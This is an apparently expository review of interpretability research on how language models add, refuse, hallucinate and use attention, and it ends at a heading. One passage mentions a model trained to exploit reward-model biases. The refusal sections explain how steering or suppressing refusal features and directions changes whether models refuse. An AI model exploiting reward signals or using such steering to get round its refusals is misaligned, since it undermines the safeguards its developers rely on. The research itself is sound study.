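h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = p(1) + p(2) + q(3) + q(4) + 2c = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

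A general "sum = 5" feature has to be active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so its input must exceed its threshold in each case, and the two inputs must total more than twice the threshold. Its inputs on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total, so at least one of them must exceed the threshold too. The feature would therefore also be active on at least one wrong sum (4 or 6). Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

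A lookup feature satisfies the constraint. Suppose p is 1 for numbers ending in 6 and 0 otherwise, q is 1 for numbers ending in 9 and 0 otherwise, c is 0, and the threshold is 1.5. The feature is active only when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9. Swapping the second numbers of 36 + 59 and 46 + 69 gives 36 + 69 and 46 + 59, which have the same final digits, so the feature is active for them too. A "sum = _5" feature can combine the outputs of several lookup features, such as those for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

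The proof assumes that the attention heads copy each number to the equals sign the same way regardless of the other number. It holds for any unit that applies a threshold to a sum of inputs. According to Ameisen and colleagues, that includes the model's own neurons as well as the transcoder's features. The proof does not cover the neurons in Llama, which multiply two such sums.

### Suppressing a digit

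Ameisen and colleagues tested the routes by setting one supernode at a time to the negative of its normal activation. When they suppressed the _6 features, the whole last-digit route weakened, including "sum = _95", while "sum ~92" stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the numbers' rough size produced the reverse pattern. The two routes are therefore largely separate in the original model, as they appear to be in the graph.

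The model's new answers are harder to explain. With _6 suppressed, it confidently output 98. The tens digit is still 9, and the last digit matches that of 9 + 9, as though the model had added the remaining 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing _9 should produce 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model output 91.

Ameisen and colleagues advise taking such numerology "with a grain of salt". The graph implies that the last digit will change while the answer stays roughly the same size, but not that the remaining digit should count twice, so 91 fits it as well as 98 does. The match with 9 + 9 may also be luck. There are nine wrong last digits, so if all were equally likely, at least one of two guesses would be right about 21 per cent of the time.

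Suppressing the "_6 + _9" feature spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers. Suppressing "sum = _95" spread them over a wider range, perhaps because "sum ~92" was still active.

To see whether the routes exist for other sums, Ameisen and colleagues examined the global weights between features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. Most of these connections made sense given the operand plots. For example, features for saying a number ending in 5 received input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8.

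### The same feature in a journal citation

The "_6 + _9" feature is also active in texts without a plus sign. The companion paper gives the example of a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes starts at minute 6 and so ends at about minute 45. The feature is also active in academic references, including one that cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995, and the model again has to add 36 and 59.

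The graph for the model's prediction of 1995 contains five recognisable features from the plain sum, 36 + 59. These combine with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the "_6 + _9" features with "_9 + _9" features, the prediction changed to 1998.

This is a stricter test than suppressing a digit, because 9 + 9 determines in advance what the new last digit should be. It also makes it unlikely that the model had memorised the year as part of the reference.

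A sum can also be a step in a longer calculation. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Haiku completes with 27, the "4 + 5" features still promote "9" as the output. But other features, which respond to the type of expression, help later parts of the model use the 9 as an intermediate result.

### Claude's description of its method

The researchers also asked Claude for the sum in an ordinary conversation and then asked how it got the answer. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. A graph for the "95" in this conversation contained the same input, lookup and sum features as before.

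The model's description is partly right, since the model uses a memorised result for 6 + 9. But the graph contains no carried 1 and no separate addition of the tens. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. It learned to add through a different process, so its method of adding need not resemble those explanations.

### A bag of heuristics

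Nikankin and colleagues had already found a similar mixture of rules in open models by analysing single neurons, without a transcoder. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In the smaller Llama, 200 neurons in each of the 16 middle and late layers, about 1.5 per cent of the total, were enough to solve the problems.

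Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it makes the right answer, 158, slightly more likely, along with nearby numbers. Other neurons respond when a number is even or falls within a certain range. The right answer gets support from many of these rules at once, and no single rule determines it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which they place somewhere between memorising answers and following a general algorithm.

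Nikankin and colleagues classified 91 per cent of the important neurons into types of rule. Accuracy was 95 per cent before they switched off any neurons. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered it by an average of 29 points on problems that the rule covers, and by less on other problems. This partial loss is consistent with several rules supporting each answer. However, they identified the types by looking at the plots, and they acknowledge that people may impose their own categories on a model this way.

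The study also examined why the model sometimes fails. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than problems it got right, but together those neurons gave slightly less support to the right answer.

The features in Claude belong to much the same families. The Claude study also shows how they connect, with rules about the inputs feeding into rules about the sum, so Ameisen and colleagues call this a "graph of heuristics" instead of a bag. Some of the agreement may come from the tools. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", but it also gives examples from Gemma 3 4B in which a feature combines a few neurons with mixed roles into one clear concept.

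### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way a model represents numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, so two of their three models are also in the heuristics study. They found that a short formula describes much of the residual stream at a number a:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

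C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. The first entry grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair gives a point that goes round a circle once every T numbers, and combining this circle with the steady growth of the first entry makes a helix.

On this account, the model adds two numbers by adding the angles of their clock hands, so the method is called the Clock algorithm. For 36 + 59, it would work like this:

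| Period T | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, minus full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The hand with period 100 would be enough if the network could read it exactly, but neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, which is easy to misread in a noisy network. On the circle with period 10, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, so the last digit is easier to read. The two hands therefore do much the same jobs as Claude's routes for rough size and last digit. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* described a similar division in 2024, with long periods for the size of the answer and short ones for properties such as whether it is even.

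To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a problem, then replaced the model's activation at that number with the helix for the original number. This raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the full original activation. When they instead used the directions along which the activations varied most, with the same number of dimensions as the helix, the logit rose by only 6.13.

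They also traced the stages of the calculation in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two helices to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn it into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers perform the central step using the identity cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but they could not isolate that calculation in the model. The helix for the sum also explained less of the behaviour in Llama than in the other two models.

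### Whether the transcoder breaks up the geometry

No rotation appears in Claude's graph. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen explain why in their part of the joint review with Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. They report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures. The training losses reward accuracy and sparsity, but they don't reward preserving the shape of the model's representations. A smooth rotation of the last-digit hand could therefore become a hundred separate entries, one for each pair of last digits. The graph for 36 + 59 would show the entry for 6 and 9 but not the rule behind them all. This criticism comes from within the project, since Ameisen is the first author of *Circuit Tracing*.

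Anthropic's later paper *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines a case in which both descriptions fit Claude 3.5 Haiku. It studies how the model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already contains. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for this count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. They also found that the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and that six dimensions capture 95 per cent of its variation.

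The ten features mark points along the curve, and mixtures of neighbouring features reproduce the stretches in between with only slight kinks. Changing the activation within the six dimensions changed where the model broke the line. The curve also made it much easier to understand how the model detects that a line is nearly full. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width. Described in terms of features, the same step consists of many small interactions, an extra burden that Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax".

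The researchers first tried to study the task without features, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They learned which curves to look for from the features. Fitting a curve is also much harder when nobody knows in advance what quantity it represents.

The most direct link between the accounts of addition comes from a study of Llama 3.1 8B. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the model questions such as "what month is six months after August?". They found that it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could find the answer by moving six places round.

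Like Claude with its journal citations, Llama uses its addition mechanism for questions that do not look like sums. Researchers showed this by moving part of Llama's internal state between prompts. When they inserted the state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they inserted the state from the August question into a plain sum, it answered 14 or sometimes, oddly, 114.

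Much of this work takes place in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons. They form groups, and each group computes the sum modulo one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. A single neuron looks like a heuristic because it responds to sums with a certain remainder. Together, the neurons in a group set the position of one clock hand. In Llama, at least, the heuristics and the clock can therefore describe the same mechanism at different scales.

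The parallelogram constraint prevents a single ordinary neuron from computing a general sum, however the model represents the numbers. A model that rotates clock hands would therefore still need many neurons that each respond to some combinations of the two numbers, and these could look like lookup entries on an operand plot. It is unknown whether Claude's lookup features are parts of a rotation, because the evidence for the helix comes from open models.

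The clock probably doesn't fully explain how Claude adds. Ameisen and colleagues found important features for numbers that start with 9 or with 95, which the periods of the helix cannot describe. Another feature promotes "simple numbers", such as small numbers, multiples of 100 and 360. Longer sums may also need a carry signal, which 36 + 59 does not. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites work by Wen and others on sums of around ten digits. In their account, the model has such a signal, and noise in it can make a digit wrong by one.

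### Labels made without the grid

Operand plots also let Ameisen and colleagues check their usual method of labelling features, which is to read the texts that activate them. They report making numerous mistakes when they had only the texts. For instance, they mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum = _5" feature because the number that followed it in the texts ended in 5. The two are easy to tell apart on an operand plot, where the first appears as dots and the second as diagonals. The wrong label would have left the lookup step out of the explanation.

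Ameisen and colleagues also had trouble telling apart features that represent rough size at different scales. Some features seemed to respond only to certain numbers, but the researchers could not tell from the texts whether this was true or those numbers were just common in the data. They expect such mistakes to be worse for the features involved in refusals, because these may come in dozens of gradations and nobody can draw a grid of every possible request.

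## Declining to answer: harmful requests and unknown names

Claude 3.5 Haiku may decline a request because it is harmful or because the model lacks the information to answer it. Lindsey and colleagues traced an example of each. When the model was asked to advertise a dangerous cleaning mixture, a chain of features led from the danger to an apology. When it was asked about an invented athlete, refusal was its default response.

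### Bleach and ammonia

Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia. It declines to write one for cleaning with both, because mixing them produces chloramine, a toxic gas. Neither substance makes the request harmful by itself, so the model has to use information it learned about the combination.

Anthropic fine-tuned Haiku to begin refusals with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues took the word "I" as a sign of the decision to refuse and traced the graph back from there. The main route is:

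1. Features for cleaning, bleach and ammonia activate features for the dangers of mixing household chemicals.
2. The danger features activate "harmful request" features, with help from features that recognise a conversation between a human and an assistant.
3. The "harmful request" features activate features for situations in which the assistant should refuse.
4. The refusal features promote "I" as the first word of an apology.

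The boundaries between the groups in steps 2 to 4 are fuzzy. "Harmful request" features are often active on the line breaks between the human's request and the word "Assistant", much as the "rabbit" features were active on the line break in the couplet.

The graph also contains features for an assistant warning a user, but the assistant and refusal features suppress them. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made the standard apology strong enough to displace a warning, which would also have been appropriate.

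Interventions in the original model supported this route and showed that knowing about the danger and classifying the request as harmful affect the answer separately. But these results cover a single request, and some refusals cannot be traced. For example, Haiku also refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software. In the graph Ameisen and colleagues computed, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not tell what had activated the refusal features.

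### Refusal features across 200 prompts

To look beyond one prompt, Lindsey and colleagues started from a general "harmful request" feature and followed its global weights, which estimate connections across many texts. The feature received input from features for particular kinds of harm and led to refusal features in deeper layers. The researchers also computed graphs for 200 varied prompts from SORRY-Bench, a dataset of harmful requests, and ranked features by average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and these were strongly connected to one another.

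The decoder vectors of these features cluster weakly into several groups by meaning. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that refusal is probably more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

The researchers also noticed that features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems, are mostly active in the kind of documents used for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. These features feed into general ones, which are mostly active when a human asks an assistant for something harmful or inappropriate. When the researchers trained dictionaries (sets of learned features) on pretraining text alone, they found very few refusal features.

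This led the researchers to hypothesize that the model learns about many separate kinds of harm during pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects these to a new general category, "harmful request", which triggers a refusal.

### What fine-tuning adds

The shortage of refusal features in those dictionaries is limited evidence that the model lacks them. A dictionary learns features for what occurs in its training text, and ordinary documents contain few refusals, so it could miss refusal features that the model has.

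Another case in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" gives the hypothesis some indirect support. Anthropic had trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One feature for these biases was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of the same 100 openings when the conversation format was removed. Fine-tuning had probably linked an existing concept to the assistant.

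*Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), by Connor Kissane and others, reports that some open base models, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned, already refuse harmful requests. The researchers also computed a refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. A direction taken from the fine-tuned model influenced refusals in the base model too. They concluded that fine-tuning often strengthens a circuit that already exists. The directions transferred less well in LLaMA 1 7B, an older model, so fine-tuning may have changed more there.

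A reader commenting on *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that two of the model families, Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, probably did not learn from unfiltered web text. The pretraining data for Qwen 2, the next version, included text written by Qwen 1.5. A base model trained on such text could have learned to refuse from examples of other assistants refusing. A direct test for Haiku would be to look for the general "harmful request" features in the model before fine-tuning.

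### One direction or several

In 2024, Andy Arditi and others argued that a single direction controls refusal in many open models. Adding it to the residual stream made the models refuse harmless requests, and they also relied on it to refuse harmful ones. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* uses this result to propose a rough mechanism in which the earlier layers compute whether to refuse, the middle layers write the result to the residual stream, and later layers act on it. The study then looked for features that feed into the refusal direction in a small Gemma model. On a prompt about hugging, the most influential feature was one for sexual content, so a specific concept came before a general signal, as in Claude.

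Claude's many refusal features could therefore be compatible with a single direction, if they all contribute to one signal. But the difference between two averages is always a single vector, so the 2024 method could not have revealed several directions at once. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other directions that control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. They found whole cones of them, with up to five dimensions. A cone with N dimensions contains every direction of the form

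r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with each λ_i ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

The vectors b₁ to b_N have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Every direction r in the cone affects refusal. The λ values cannot be negative because subtracting one of the vectors could counteract the others.

Perpendicular directions can still influence each other through the nonlinear steps in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions where intervening on one doesn't affect the others, and again found more than one. Lindsey and colleagues consider their clusters of features consistent with a cone.

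In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three open models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The refused requests included harmful ones, incomplete ones, and ones that required abilities the model lacks. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or abilities. Some of these differences may reflect the topics of the prompts, because each direction comes from a different set of requests.

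Although the directions differ, steering along any of them had much the same effect on whether the model refused. In Gemma 2 9B, every direction raised refusals to at least 92 per cent for requests the model should refuse and at least 93 per cent for harmless ones. Differences between directions would be hard to see with rates this close to 100 per cent, but Joad and colleagues report the same overall trade-off with weaker steering. The wording of the refusals did vary with the direction. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, while the one for incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion.

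Joad and colleagues explain this with a small core of features shared by all kinds of refusal and many others specific to one or a few kinds. They examined only the token just before the model's answer, so their analysis leaves out earlier steps such as recognising a dangerous mixture. The Claude graph includes those steps, but only for one prompt.

A single token can also carry both general and specific information. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reads an overall refusal score from a model's state at the last token of the prompt. From the same state, a simple classifier could distinguish ten categories of harm. On average, it ranked a prompt from a given category above one from outside it 94 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels. The figure was already 90 per cent in the first block of the network, so much of this information may come straight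 from the words of the prompt. The classifier's accuracy also doesn't show whether the model uses the information when it refuses.

### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

Pretraining rewards a model for guessing. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball", although Batkin is an invented person. When they asked the same thing in a conversation, Haiku apologised and said it could not find a record of a sports figure with that name.

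In the graph for the apology, features related to sport promote the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. These features are active when an assistant questions the premise of a request or lacks the information to answer. They have two main inputs:

- Features that are active in conversations between a human and an assistant in general.
- "Unknown name" features, which receive input from the tokens of the name and from a general feature for first names.

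Lindsey and colleagues infer that, by default, the model treats a name as unfamiliar and a question as one it cannot answer. It would not need to search for information about Batkin and fail to find any before declining. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, calls this default behavior counter-intuitive.

When the same question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, Haiku overrides its default of declining to answer. Features for Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, and all of these suppress "can't answer". The features for Jordan and for sport then lead Haiku to answer "Basketball".

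In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and others had already found similar features in Gemma, which were active almost exclusively on known entities or almost exclusively on unknown ones. When the researchers strengthened a "known" feature in a question about a made-up athlete, the model became more likely to invent an answer. The Claude study adds an account of how such features connect to the refusal.

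Lindsey and colleagues tested the connections by changing one group of features at a time. Each strength in the table is a multiple of the higher of the group's activations on the two original prompts.

| Name in the question | Features changed | Strength | Most likely start of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | – | Apology, 99.7% |
| Batkin | Known answer | 5× | Chess, 51% |
| Batkin | Can't answer | −10× | Chess, 39% |
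| Batkin | Unknown name | −20× | Chess, 88% |
| Jordan | None | – | Basketball, 99.9% |
| Jordan | Can't answer | 20× | Apology, 54% |
| Jordan | Known answer | −20× | Words such as "Hypothetical", 91% |
| Jordan | Unknown name | 20× | Basketball, 99% |

Most of the results fit the graph, but the interventions used very high strengths. The model still gave "Basketball" a probability of 34 per cent when "can't answer" was set to 20 times its normal activation. As with the acronym graph, the researchers suspect that their features capture only part of the mechanism.

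The last row contradicts the simplest reading of the graph. If "unknown name" features activate "can't answer", strengthening them should make the model apologise. When they were strengthened, "can't answer" stayed at 8 per cent of its activation on the Batkin prompt, and even stronger steering broke the model before it refused.

One possible reason is that the "known answer" features were still fully active on the Jordan prompt and kept "can't answer" suppressed. Another is that the "unknown name" label is wrong or too narrow. The "unknown name" features respond consistently to surnames, and the researchers chose the label based on their place in the circuit. Strengthening "unknown name" while suppressing "known answer" more mildly would help tell these explanations apart.

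### The paper Karpathy did not write

If recognizing a name switches off the refusal, a familiar name might switch it off even when the model doesn't know the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of their co-authors, Haiku said it could not confidently name a paper.

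On the Batson question, none of the "known answer" features were active. Strengthening them to 5 times their normal activation made Haiku say that Batson had written several papers, though it still declined to give a title. At 15 times, it invented a book called "The Batson Principle".

On the Karpathy question, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active without any intervention, and they suppressed the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When the researchers strongly suppressed the "known answer" features, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and Haiku eventually declined to name a paper.

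Lindsey and colleagues therefore think the error occurred because Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal when it shouldn't have, and the model then guessed. The guess was plausible because Karpathy is known for work on deep learning, and the ImageNet paper is one of the best-known papers in that field.

The Karpathy example doesn't fit Anthropic's description of such misfires as cases where the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. Haiku's guess was from the right field, and in the longer version of its answer, it corrects itself and names a paper that Karpathy did co-write. It seems to have begun answering before it had retrieved the right title.

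It is also unclear how much information this circuit carries about the model's own knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model may simply be using a name's familiarity to estimate whether it will be able to answer.

### Features that matter because they are off

The "can't answer" features help explain why Haiku names Jordan's sport, because they would have produced an apology if nothing had suppressed them. Attribution graphs normally include only active features, and an example with invented numbers shows what they leave out. In this example, a "can't answer" feature becomes active when its total input exceeds 1.

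| Source of input | Batkin prompt | Jordan prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 3 | 3 |
| Unknown name | 2 | 0 |
| Known answer | 0 | −5 |
| Total | 5 | −2 |

On the Jordan prompt, the total is below the threshold, so the feature is off and the graph omits it, along with the −5 edge that leads to it. The graph shows only a path from Jordan to basketball, with no sign that the model had to overcome a refusal.

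Adding the inactive feature by hand would restore the missing edge, but a researcher first has to know which of the transcoder's millions of features to add. Ameisen and colleagues solved this by pairing a question about a known person with one about an unknown person and looking at the features that were active on at least one of the two. The "can't answer" features were active on the Batkin prompt, so the researchers could then look for what suppressed them on the Jordan prompt.

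Ameisen and colleagues expect such contrastive pairs to be important in many circuit analyses. The drawback is that researchers must first think of a suitable comparison, whereas attribution graphs are appealing partly because they can reveal mechanisms nobody had guessed.

Ameisen and colleagues also suggest searching for inactive features that are "one ablation away", meaning that removing one other feature would activate them. In the invented example, removing "known answer" would raise the total from −2 to 3 and switch the "can't answer" feature on. The search would miss an inactive feature if two others each suppressed it strongly enough to keep it off, because removing either one would not activate it.

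Refusal circuits may contain other features that are hard to find this way. Joad and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Prakash and others on "hydra" features, which stay dormant unless earlier refusal features are suppressed. They resemble the backup name movers in GPT-2, which took over when Wang's group knocked out the main ones. Comparing two ordinary prompts would not reveal such features if they were inactive on both.

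## Older circuits under the new method: greater-than and induction

A new method of circuit analysis should be able to find the circuits that older methods found. The greater-than and induction circuits test different parts of an attribution graph. In GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit, the main computation happens in the MLP layers, which transcoders are designed to explain. Induction depends on which tokens attention heads attend to, which an attribution graph does not explain.

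### Greater-than in GPT-2 small

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A war cannot end before it begins, so the next two digits should be above 32. Their main measure was the probability difference:

Σ_{y > YY} p_y − Σ_{y ≤ YY} p_y

YY is the last two digits of the start year, and p_y is the probability of the two-digit continuation y. Over 10,000 sentences, the difference averaged 81.7 per cent. A model that always answered "99" would also score well, so the paper also checked that the probability jumps at the start year. The year just after it was on average 6 percentage points more likely than the year just before.

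To find the parts responsible, they used path patching, the technique from the GPT-2 name study. They made a copy of each sentence with a start year ending in 01. A component that reads the copy should promote every year after 01, including impossible ones, so patching it in does most damage where the component matters. The resulting circuit has seven attention heads and the last four MLP layers, numbered 8 to 11:

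1. The heads, in layers 5 to 9, read the start year and copy it to the end of the sentence.
2. MLP layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years after it.
3. MLP layer 11 raises roughly the first 50 years after it, which puts a limit on the length of the war.

The probability difference was still 72.7 per cent, about nine-tenths of the original, when every component outside the circuit received the altered sentences. It fell to −36.6 per cent when only the circuit received them, meaning that the model gave impossible years more probability than possible ones. These tests included the MLP layers, whereas the name study had left all of them intact.

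### Goodfire's replication

In June 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire repeated the analysis with a CLT in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. Its CLT for GPT-2 small had 589,824 features and was trained on 100 million tokens of web text. The researchers computed a graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely continuations.

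They then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different start years and calculated how strongly each feature promotes each end year t:

score(t) = a (d · u_t)

Here a is the feature's activation, d is the sum of its decoder vectors over all the layers it writes to, and u_t is the vector the model uses to compute t's logit. Plotting start years against end years gives a grid much like an operand plot.

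The replication recovered the broad outline. Many features linked the token "11" to the end of the sentence, as expected if attention heads copy the start year there. The most influential features promoted large numbers. One layer 8 feature, the top input to the answer "18", is active just before later dates in texts full of dates, including one in Roman numerals. Another also responds to prices and percentages.

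The features mostly lack a clear dependence on the start year. The layer 8 feature strongly promotes years above 60 whatever the start year, so it would support "62" even for a war that began in 1790. Other features are very narrow. One matters only for start years from 06 to 14 and promotes end years from about 10 to 30, and another matters only for the start year 11. Another feature, ranked 14th of 137, works against the task by promoting small numbers.

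The formula partly explains this. Neither d nor u_t depends on the prompt, so changing the start year can only scale a feature's whole pattern up or down, and no single feature can move its cutoff from 12 to 33. The same is true of a neuron, which also writes a fixed vector in proportion to its activation. The model therefore has to combine units that are active for different start years, so we should expect narrow features. But Goodfire found that the features were narrower than the original neurons and more like entries in a lookup table. The researchers compare them with Claude's addition features and ask how they relate to the helix.

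The researchers also found structure that the 2023 study had not reported. One feature promotes even end years after odd start years. It is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons", so they interpret it as a general feature for opposites. Another feature promotes multiples of 5, and a third promotes numbers ending in 2, mostly after years ending in 1.

These labels are tentative, because the grids and the example texts often don't match. For example, the feature that matters only for the start year 11 on the grid is active before many different small numbers in ordinary text. The researchers chose by hand which features to present, and they report no interventions. They also did not measure how much of the task the features account for, so the result can't be compared with the nine-tenths that the original circuit accounts for. They suggest that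 selecting features over many prompts might give a cleaner result.

The seven attention heads are also missing. Goodfire looked only at features at the last token, but even a fuller graph would not have listed the heads, because the edges between features include the heads' effects.

### Aunt Sally and the end of the war

Attention heads perform almost all of the computation in induction. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier "Sally" token to features for saying "Sally" and to the output. These edges show where the name came from, but they don't explain why the heads attended to that token.

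The likely reason is that "Sally" came after "Aunt" the first time. Earlier methods could show this in two-layer models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that the case "might even be seen as a kind of regression".

The same gap is more serious in a multiple-choice question. The researchers asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph for the answer "B" leads back to the letter B in the list and to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It omits the interesting step, in which the model picks out 1945 as the right year. The researchers found three "correct answer" features on that option by hand, and interventions showed that these features were crucial, but the researchers could only guess how they steered attention.

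Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless". They say they concentrated on cases where attention was not central. The success of the published cases is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work on an arbitrary prompt.

### What a head copies and where it looks

An attention head does two separable things. For a query position q and a key position k, it computes a score:

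score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

Here x_q and x_k are the residual stream at the two positions, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. A function called softmax turns the scores for all key positions into attention weights A_qk, which add up to 1. The head then writes

output(q) = Σ_k A_qk W_OV x_k

where W_OV combines its value and output matrices. The QK part determines where the head looks, and the OV part determines what it copies from there.

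An attribution graph holds the attention weights A_qk fixed, so it includes the OV part of attention and leaves out the QK part. If a feature affects the answer only by changing where a head attends, the graph has no edge for that effect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey from September, still lists this as a limitation of graphs built with CLTs.

### Tracing attention through pairs of features

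Anthropic published a repair in July 2025. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the formula for the score. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs, with one feature from each position:

score(q, k) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j)

Here a_i and b_j are the feature activations at the query and key positions, and v_i and v_j are the features' directions. Further terms cover biases and whatever the features fail to reconstruct. Each term for a pair of features is a QK attribution. It multiplies the two activations, so it is zero if either feature is off. An ordinary edge has a single source, so it cannot represent this dependence on two features.

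Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attention score from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" is the sum of two terms. Matching aunt-and-uncle features at the two positions add 6, and a general preference for names adds 3, for a total of 9. Another name in the text, "Tom", scores only the 3 for being a name. If these were the only two candidates, softmax would give "Sally" 99.8 per cent of the attention. Without the aunt-and-uncle feature on "Sally", both names would score 3 and get half each.

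The example also shows a weakness of the method. It explains scores, but a head's attention to a position depends on how that position's score compares with the others. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores for every position, but they have to look by hand for the pairs that kept a head from attending elsewhere.

They also need to know which heads to examine. For each edge from a feature s at position k to a feature t at position q, they calculate a "head loading" for every head:

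a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_OV v_s) A_qk

An attention head can contribute to the edge between two features. With transcoders, those features can be many layers apart, and the number of possible chains of heads between them grows exponentially with that distance. The researchers therefore switched to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. With this change, the effects of MLP layers are no longer linear, so the edges may be harder to interpret or may hold only for the prompt being studied.

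#### Induction in Haiku

With these tools, Kamath and colleagues recovered both steps of induction:

1. At the first "Sally", a small set of heads looks back at "Aunt" and brings over the information that the last token was "Aunt". The main pairs join "first name" features on "Sally" with features on "Aunt" for titles that come before a name, such as "Mr."
2. At the second "Aunt", other heads look for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. They find "Sally" and copy it.

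To test the second step, the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from "Sally", but only where they entered the QK part of the chosen heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead. This effect required changing roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, so other heads had probably been compensating, like the backup name movers in GPT-2.

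In two-layer models, an induction head matches the current token against records, stored at earlier positions, of the token that came before each. Haiku does this too, but it also matches words by meaning. When the name was "Aunt Mary Sue" and the prompt ended in "Aunt Mary", the two kinds of match contributed separately. "Mary" features matched features for a token after "Mary", and features for aunts and uncles matched each other. The study left out positional information, which should matter when a text mentions several aunts.

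#### The right option, and a yellow banana

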